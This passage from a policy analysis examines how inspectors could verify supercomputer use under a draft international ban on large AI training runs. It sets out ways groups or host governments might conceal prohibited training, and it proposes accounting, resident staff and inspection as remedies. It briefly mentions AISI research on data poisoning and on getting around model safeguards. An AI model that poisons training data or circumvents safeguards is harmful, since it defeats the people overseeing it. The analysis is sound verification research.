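### What an outsider can learn from one award

Award NAIRR240294 paid for the computing behind *Hubble* (2025), a set of language models for studying how such models memorise their training data. The public list would give an outsider the lead researcher, the abstract and the resources. The paper's acknowledgements add that the work used 200,000 GPU-hours on a cluster of 64 A100s in Nvidia's DGX Cloud. Running all 64 chips without a break, this would take

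200,000 ÷ 64 = 3,125 hours,

or about 130 days. At 40% utilisation, the hours could supply 9 × 10^22 FLOP, nine times the approval threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Even at the chips' peak speed the total would be only 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the figure is complete, an outsider can therefore rule out a run above the draft's ban without seeing any logs.

The total does not show whether one large model used most of the hours or several models had equal shares, and an inspector would need to know which runs exceeded the threshold. The paper's account of the models would help with this. Checking whether the original plan had changed would be harder, because the proposal is confidential. The 200,000 hours are also for "the results and models presented in this work", so they may not include failed runs or experiments that the team left out.

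The models are better evidence than the acknowledgement, because an inspector could download one, test what it can do and perhaps rerun part of its training. The team probably released many versions, since Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, provided more than 100 terabytes of storage for distributing them. That is enough for 5,000 copies of a model with 10 billion weights.

Most awards will not be documented this well. The University of Illinois School of Information Sciences (2025) announced that one of its researchers had received 4,000 node-hours on TACC's Vista to measure how individual pieces of training data influence generative models. Assuming one Grace Hopper chip per node, the award could supply 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the approval threshold. But he could use the time to train many small models or to analyse a large one that someone else trained. Under the draft's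 rules for existing models, which model he uses could matter more than the number of hours, and the announcement does not identify it.

### Missing reports and unused hours

How well a reporting duty works depends on the penalty for ignoring it. ACCESS withholds half of the computing credits for small and medium-sized projects until the group submits a progress report of up to three pages. Like the British trial month, this makes further computing depend on what the project has already done, though ACCESS relies on the group's own account of it.

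The New England Research Cloud (NERC), a service outside the four programmes, blocks new requests instead. According to NERC's *Project and Individual Allocation Annual Review Process*, project leaders must confirm their members and enter their publications once a year, and cannot request or renew an allocation until they do. The software sends no reminder, so some late reviews will be honest mistakes. A temporary block suits those cases well, but would be less effective against a group that already had all the computing it needed.

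Programmes also penalise groups for using too little of their allocation. NAIRR can reduce the allocation of a project that falls behind. NERSC, a US Department of Energy computing centre, takes back time from projects that have not used enough of it in the first nine months (*Allocation Reductions*). ACCESS may give its largest users less the next year if they leave a lot unused.

Such penalties keep scarce machines busy, but they could work against an agreement. Suppose the flood group gets good results after 60 of its 80 training runs. It has 2,000 GPU-hours left and may look like a poor planner if it returns them. If a student suggests using those hours to try a language model, the professor would have a reason to agree. An agreement should let groups return hours without a penalty and require a new declaration for any new use.

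The request numbers make it easy to measure how many users comply with the publication rule. Someone could take all NAIRR awards that ended at least a year ago, search for papers that cite their numbers, and ask the remaining groups what happened. A missing paper would not prove a breach, since experiments fail and journals are slow. But if half of the awards had no public result after two years, an inspectorate could hardly rely on publication to learn what users had done with the computing time.

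### Comparing papers with machine logs

Publication is most useful when an inspector can compare it with records that the researchers did not write. For the flood group, the public list shows 8,000 GPU-hours, and the centre's logs show that it used all of them. Its final report describes 80 trainings of 100 hours each. Its paper, however, presents only 60, leaving

8,000 − (60 × 100) = 2,000 GPU-hours

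without a published result.

The gap between the paper and the logs probably has an innocent explanation, because scientists rarely have room in a paper for every failed experiment. Comparing only these two records would raise many false alarms. The final report could close most of the gap by including a table of every training run, with its model, dataset and GPU-hours. The group needs such notes for its own work anyway. Inspectors could then choose a few runs from the table and ask for their code.

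A dishonest group could make the table match the logs by reporting 20 stages of work on a language model as 20 failed flood experiments, since nobody would expect failed experiments to appear in a paper. Requiring the table still has some value, because it commits the group to a false account in advance, and rerunning one of the supposed failures could prove that the group lied.

A bigger weakness is that publication comes late. The Hubble award appears to date from 2024, judging by its number, and the paper came out in October 2025. That delay does little harm if the purpose is to study how researchers used public money. Under a ban on large training runs, however, someone could have copied a prohibited model many times before the paper appeared. Publication can therefore help inspectors decide which groups to trust with another award, but preventing the first breach would require hardware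 limits and checks during training.

### When open release conflicts with an agreement

Publishing results openly could also spread what an agreement is meant to contain. One of NAIRR's six current focus areas is creating open-source AI tools, models, datasets and methods. Some of those methods could be prohibited under Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues, and governments could not then support their publication.

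Suppose a university team publishes a way to train language models with half the computation. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Anyone who read the paper could get the same result from a hidden cluster of that size in 365 days. The university would have used its chips lawfully and reported every hour of use, but its paper would have made illegal training easier elsewhere.

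Releasing a model can save a secret group even more time. If inspectors approved a training run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP and the team then posted the weights online, a secret group could add the last 10^23 FLOP needed to reach 10^24 in 73 days on the same 16 chips.

A team can report to an inspectorate without telling the public, and programmes already separate reporting from publication. NAIRR's reviewers sign confidentiality agreements, and NIH keeps models trained on protected genomes among approved users. Under an agreement, the public list could show the institution, the field and the amount of computing, while inspectors received the table of training runs. The flood group could publish as usual because it used established methods, but a team with a more efficient training method would wait for a ruling before releasing its paper, code or weights.

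This arrangement could damage doctoral students' careers, because they need publications and a ruling might take a year. Other scientists could not check the withheld work, so errors and false claims would be easier to miss. NSF would also have to change its open-results rule, since the team could not follow both that rule and the duty to withhold results.

Confidential reports could spread dangerous methods too. The draft's inspectors come from the United States and China, so a full description of a better training method would reach both governments. Routine reports should therefore leave out the method and give quantities, chip types and the identity of the model. Inspectors could read the method at the university without taking a copy. Even an abstract can reveal too much, because a rival who learns that a certain approach halves the computing needed knows which approach to investigate.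 The programme could withhold such an abstract and still publish the size of the award, so that outsiders could see how much computing went to projects they could not read about.

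## Reserved government capacity and host-state control

Published award lists and final reports cover the projects that outside users applied for. Governments and the institutes that own the machines also use them, often without an open call. On some European supercomputers, almost two-thirds of computing time is allocated outside EuroHPC JU's calls, so an inspector who read every EuroHPC award would still not know how most of the time on such a machine was used.

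### The host country's share of a European machine

The EU's share of a machine's time depends on how much the EU paid. The 2021 regulation on EuroHPC JU limits the share to 50% on the largest machines and 35% on mid-range ones. On Karolina, a Czech supercomputer, 35% of the capacity goes to projects from EuroHPC JU's calls, according to IT4Innovations' *Gain access to European supercomputers including Karolina*, which leaves 65% as the Czech share.

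The country hosting a EuroHPC machine gets the computing time that does not go to the EU. If several countries paid for the machine, they agree on how to divide this national time. The regulation does not reserve national time for universities, companies or ministries, so governments can divide it as they like. EuroHPC JU's governing board must monitor which countries and types of user receive the EU's time, but it has no such duty for national time. The use of the whole machine must "focus on civilian applications", which does not rule out some military work.

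The calls for AI cover an even smaller part of a machine. Under the June 2025 access policy, industrial AI and AI for Science can together have up to 55% of the EU's share:

0.55 × 0.35 ≈ 19%

0.55 × 0.50 ≈ 28%

These calls therefore account for at most 19% to 28% of a machine's time, depending on its class.

Some of the EU's share also bypasses the open calls. The governing board can set special rules for projects it considers strategic. Destination Earth, an EU project to build a digital model of the planet, is probably an example: in November 2026 EuroHPC JU listed a board decision on its computing time in 2027 and 2028. The EU can also demand direct access in an emergency, or when it considers access essential for its security and defence. EuroHPC JU's executive director must then grant it, despite the organisation's civilian focus. The EU has amended the regulation twice since 2021,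 so some of these details may have changed.

### Dedicated time on Isambard-AI

The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) guarantees dedicated computing time to two government bodies. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses, and the Sovereign AI Unit supports British AI companies. Each decides how to use its time. The roadmap does not give either body's share as a percentage.

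AISI uses Isambard-AI. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* mentions AISI's work there with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data to change its behaviour. BriCS does not list AISI among its application routes, presumably because outsiders cannot apply for AISI's time on the machine.

The Sovereign AI Unit's use is easier to follow. The unit offers time to a few companies that it considers strategically significant, and the UK government announced that each startup the unit backs can have up to 1 million GPU-hours. On Isambard-AI, that could supply about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the draft by Scher and colleagues allows for one training run. The unit decides which companies get this time, and it also wants the companies it backs to succeed.

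Some of the reserved time can go to security research. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) invited university and public-sector researchers to propose short projects in four fields, including "AI for defence and national security". The call was open for about a week, and an independent panel of AI researchers judged the proposals.

It is tempting to work out the reserved share by subtraction. The AI Open Access call had a budget of 8 million GPU-hours, and UKRI budgeted 2 million for Innovator. Even if projects used all of this on Isambard-AI in one year, it would come to

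10 million ÷ 47.7 million ≈ 21%

of the machine's capacity. But the other 79% is not a measure of government use. It includes Gateway and Rapid Access projects, awards from other calls, the University of Bristol's own projects and maintenance. Only the government can supply the actual figure.

Reserved capacity should be stated in GPU-hours or FLOP rather than as a percentage. The roadmap includes plans to expand AIRR from 21 to 420 exaflops by 2030, which would give a body with a fixed percentage 20 times as much computing.

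### AIST's own use of ABCI

AIST's *Terms of Use for the Shared High-Performance Computer, ABCI* (2018, last amended August 2020) governed use by the institute's own research units. A unit had to apply, and an administrator checked that the work was research or development. The work also had to be compatible with public welfare, the national interest and AIST's own business. Employees of a partner organisation could lead a group under the same terms if they had a joint research contract with AIST, so some "internal" use could be a company's project.

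AIST charged its own units for points, much as it charged outside customers. Joint research teams that had acquired enough points could apply for more for free, so an inspector should count the points a team spent as well as the money it paid.

These terms may be out of date. According to ABCI, AIST's units have since April 2024 applied under the agreement of AIST Solutions, the company that sells ABCI's time. This would help an inspector, because one company should have records of both internal and external use. To find AIST's share of ABCI 3.0, the inspector would need the number of points AIST's units spent and the total.

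### Agency discretion and the Genesis Mission

Public computers in the United States belong to federal agencies, national laboratories and universities, and most serve several programmes. NAIRR depends on what these owners contribute. An agency that needs more computing time for its own work can offer NAIRR less without changing NAIRR's rules on eligibility or review.

The Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI, could lead agencies to do this. The Department of Energy leads the Mission and owns Frontier and Aurora, so it could direct more of their time to the Mission without asking NAIRR.

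Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the NAIRR operations centre, told Bruch that the centre is aligned with the Mission because it helps researchers obtain computing and data. This shared aim does not give the Mission a right to NAIRR's GPU-hours, and Bruch does not report that the Mission is allocated a percentage of any machine. Under an agreement, each agency would have to declare how much time the Mission received on its machines, separately from the awards that INCITE and NAIRR already publish.

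### Protecting other countries from the host

Vetting helps a host government keep out users who might steal data, waste computing time or pass a model to a hostile state. A treaty has to protect other countries from the host government itself, because that government has authority over the building, the staff and the access rules. The vetting in the four programmes was not meant to provide that protection.

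A host can reassign a machine without breaking the programme's rules. The UK government reserves the right to pause AI Open Access projects for "urgent national requirements". AIST's 2020 terms let it prioritise emergency work, and EuroHPC JU must provide computing time for the EU's security when asked. These powers are sensible in a flood or a pandemic, but they mean that an inspector could not rely on a rule breach as a warning sign.

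The host can also classify a project and forbid staff to discuss it. Isambard-AI's ordinary terms exclude information classified above OFFICIAL, but this would not prevent a secret training run. A ministry could train a language model on public text, without putting any secret data on the machine, and classify the finished model afterwards.

The host can also change the rules or the people who apply them. AIST's terms allowed the administrator to alter the entire service at any time. In Britain, a new government disbanded the department responsible for AIRR in 2026 and created another. Computer Weekly reported a warning from Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, that such a change takes 12 months. If a treaty gave duties to a named department, a routine reorganisation like this might leave nobody responsible for them during that time, so the treaty should give the duties to the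 state.

### Half of Isambard-AI for three months

Suppose the British defence ministry wants half of Isambard-AI for 91 days. UKRI and BIST pause enough projects to free 2,724 chips, which supply

2,724 × 24 × 91 ≈ 5.9 million GPU-hours.

At 40% utilisation, the ministry could perform about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than eight times the draft's limit for a single training run. It would pass that limit in less than eleven days.

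The paused researchers would be the first outsiders to notice. UKRI and BIST promise as much warning as possible, so the researchers might learn that their computing jobs had to stop for a national requirement, but not what had replaced them. BriCS would have a much better record, including the accounts, chips and running times, while UKRI and BIST would have a record of their own decision to pause the projects.

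The ministry's takeover would be hard to detect from Isambard-AI's total GPU-hours or electricity use, which would stay about the same because the ministry's jobs would replace other jobs. Comparing UKRI's awards with BriCS's usage records would not help either, because the bodies that award the time would have approved the takeover.

The table shows what would happen to the information if a ministry took half of a machine in each programme.

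| Machine | Record of the takeover | Who would have it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | Job records and the decision to pause projects | BriCS, UKRI and BIST | Immediately |
| EuroHPC machine | Annual audit report and data on the use of access time | EuroHPC JU's governing board | By 31 January of the next year |
| ABCI 3.0 | Contract, invoice and usage records | AIST Solutions and the ministry | From the purchase of points |
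| US federal machine | The centre's job records | The centre and the agency that owns the machine | Immediately |

Only the European report would go to other governments, through their seats on the governing board. The regulation requires a certified audit of users' access times and does not limit it to the EU's share, so it is broader than the corresponding rule for gigafactories. But the board would receive the report late. If the takeover lasted from February to April 2027, the report could arrive in January 2028, nine months after the takeover ended. The report would also cover computing time, so it might not show what the ministry had trained.

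A European host could arrange the takeover without affecting users in other countries. The EU never has more than half of a machine's time, so the host could give the other half to a ministry and still provide all the time it owed the EU. Czech researchers might complain about losing access to Karolina, but a Portuguese team with a EuroHPC award could keep using it.

In Japan, the size of the bill would be conspicuous. At the discounted rate for reserved nodes, half of ABCI 3.0 for 91 days would cost

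383 × 91 × 270 ≈ 9.4 million points,

or about 2.1 billion yen at the 2024 price. However, the Japanese government could be behind both sides of that sale. In a declared emergency, AIST might also run the ministry's work without selling it any points.

If an agreement gave research machines faster approvals and fewer checks than military ones, a government would have a reason to move its prohibited work there. Without these advantages, a government planning to cheat would probably choose a military data centre, which is more discreet than a university computer with hundreds of users who might complain. This is a good reason not to spend the whole inspection budget on public machines. A cheating government could also explain its takeover of a university computer by pointing to a real emergency.

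### Accounting for the whole machine

The cheapest remedy is to make the host account for every GPU-hour, including the hours outside the open calls. For each period, the entries would have to add up to everything the chips could have supplied:

open projects + government work + the operator's own work + maintenance + idle time = number of chips × hours

Isambard-AI can supply 11.9 million GPU-hours in 91 days. In the example, the host would have to account for the ministry's 5.9 million GPU-hours. If it reported them as maintenance, the electricity use would be suspiciously high for maintenance. If it spread them across university projects, inspectors could check the figures with the researchers, as they could for donated cloud time.

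A quarterly account would arrive too late, because the ministry could pass 10^24 FLOP in little more than four days with 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. Inspectors would need new figures every day or two, at least for large users.

Reporting the hours used for security work would reveal when that work increased. A rival that saw the defence ministry's hours triple overnight might guess that a crisis had begun. The agreement could reduce this risk by letting the host keep a small amount of work secret and report it only when it exceeded the limit. Even at an H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, reaching 10^24 FLOP takes about 140,000 GPU-hours.

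A host whose secret allowance was smaller than the ban's threshold could not train a banned model on that machine. The allowance would have to be a total for many years, because if it renewed annually, a ministry could continue training the same model each January. It would also have to cover all of the country's machines together.

This allowance would be very small, about what 16 chips supply in a year, or 0.3% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity. If AISI used more than that for confidential tests, Britain would have to reveal something about them. If the ban were set at 10^27 FLOP, the allowance would be 1,000 times larger, or almost three years of the whole machine's capacity. Accounting alone could then be enough, even if the host never explained its security work.

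### Foreign or international staff

Accounts are more credible if the host does not produce them alone. An engineer from the treaty's inspectorate could work at the computing centre with permission to read the scheduler's records. She would see on the first day that 2,724 chips had been reassigned. She might not know what the ministry was doing with them, but she could report the change before the training run reached the limit.

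The host would have to show an inspector the account names, sizes and times of its security jobs, or at least enough of them to check the total computing use. It would probably want to vet her, and it might move the most sensitive records to a system she could not read. She could still report that part of the machine was now hidden from her. A government with a legitimate reason for secrecy would then have to accept the suspicion this caused or answer questions about it.

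The engineer's nationality would matter. Britain's roadmap favours partnerships with "like-minded" countries, and Britain would probably accept a Canadian or French engineer more readily than a Chinese one. But China would have little reason to trust a close ally of Britain to report a British violation. Staff from several countries, including a rival, would be more convincing, but the host would have to give up more secrecy.

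The host also controls visas and entry to the building. It could expel the engineer just before violating the agreement, as governments sometimes expel diplomats. The agreement could allow an immediate inspection after any expulsion, so that the host gained only a few days before inspectors arrived.

### Joint ownership

EuroHPC JU shows how governments can share a supercomputer. It owns its largest machines outright and its mid-range ones jointly with national authorities. EU law governs each hosting agreement, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can decide disputes. If a host took some of the EU's computing time without permission, users would notice the loss and EuroHPC JU could enforce the agreement.

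This works better against a host that takes someone else's share than against one that misuses its own. The governing board would also depend on the host's computing centre to stop a job. Joint ownership would not last for the machine's whole life either. EuroHPC JU can transfer one of the largest machines to its host after five years, and a mid-range one goes to the host once it is fully depreciated. A treaty would need conditions that still apply to the chips after a transfer.

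The owners could also break the agreement together. EuroHPC JU has to give time to work that the EU considers essential for its defence, so European co-owners might offer little protection to the United States or China. Reassuring them would require an American or Chinese body to be one of the owners, and European defence ministries are unlikely to accept that for machines they use.

A host that jointly owns a machine cannot take over all of it in a crisis without its partners' consent. Its partners could also ask for information about security work under the contract. But joint ownership brings funding. The EU pays up to half the cost of its largest supercomputers, and an international fund could offer something similar to a host that keeps its machine open.

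### Inspection and separate machines

Inspectors could go further than a resident engineer and examine the ministry's code, data and saved models, as the draft treaties would allow. Under its regulation, EuroHPC JU must already give Commission staff and auditors access to its premises and the information they need, and the EU's anti-fraud office can make on-the-spot checks. These powers concern the use of money, so they would not allow an auditor to examine a model for dangerous abilities.

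The regulation also lets the governing board give computing time to international organisations in justified cases if this serves the EU's interests. This rule might be more useful, because a treaty inspectorate could use it to request time and rerun a suspicious job on the same kind of chip. The host would still have to hand over the code.

Britain once considered a domestic form of inspection. In 2024 PoliticsHome reported that AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, would help approve projects on Isambard-AI and be able to examine the code that ran on it, though the details were not yet settled. AISI's staff would have the right skills, but AISI is part of the British government and has its own dedicated time on the machine, so another country would want somebody else to check AISI's work too.

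Full inspection would reveal the most about a host's secret work. The ministry's code might show which threats it was preparing for or which data it had collected. Even AISI, whose purpose is to make AI safer, would have reasons to refuse. It tries to find ways around the safeguards of advanced models, and a complete record of a successful test could help someone misuse the model. Inspectors who read such material on site would still remember it, even if they took no copies.

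The host could avoid much of this by moving its security work to a separate machine. It would register that machine as an ordinary government facility, with whatever monitoring the agreement required there. The research machine would then run only work that inspectors could see. This would be expensive, because the government would have to buy chips that might sit idle in quiet months. Security researchers would also lose access to the country's largest public computer. A separate partition for security work would be cheaper, but the host would have less freedom to expand the work in a crisis.

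The agreement would still need an emergency rule that let the host take over research chips immediately but required it to notify the inspectorate within 24 hours. Those chips would lose their research status until the takeover ended. If the ministry was forecasting the spread of a disease, it could say so, and inspectors could confirm that the jobs were simulations. If it refused to explain 5.9 million GPU-hours, the other governments would have to decide, while they could still stop the run, whether to demand an inspection.
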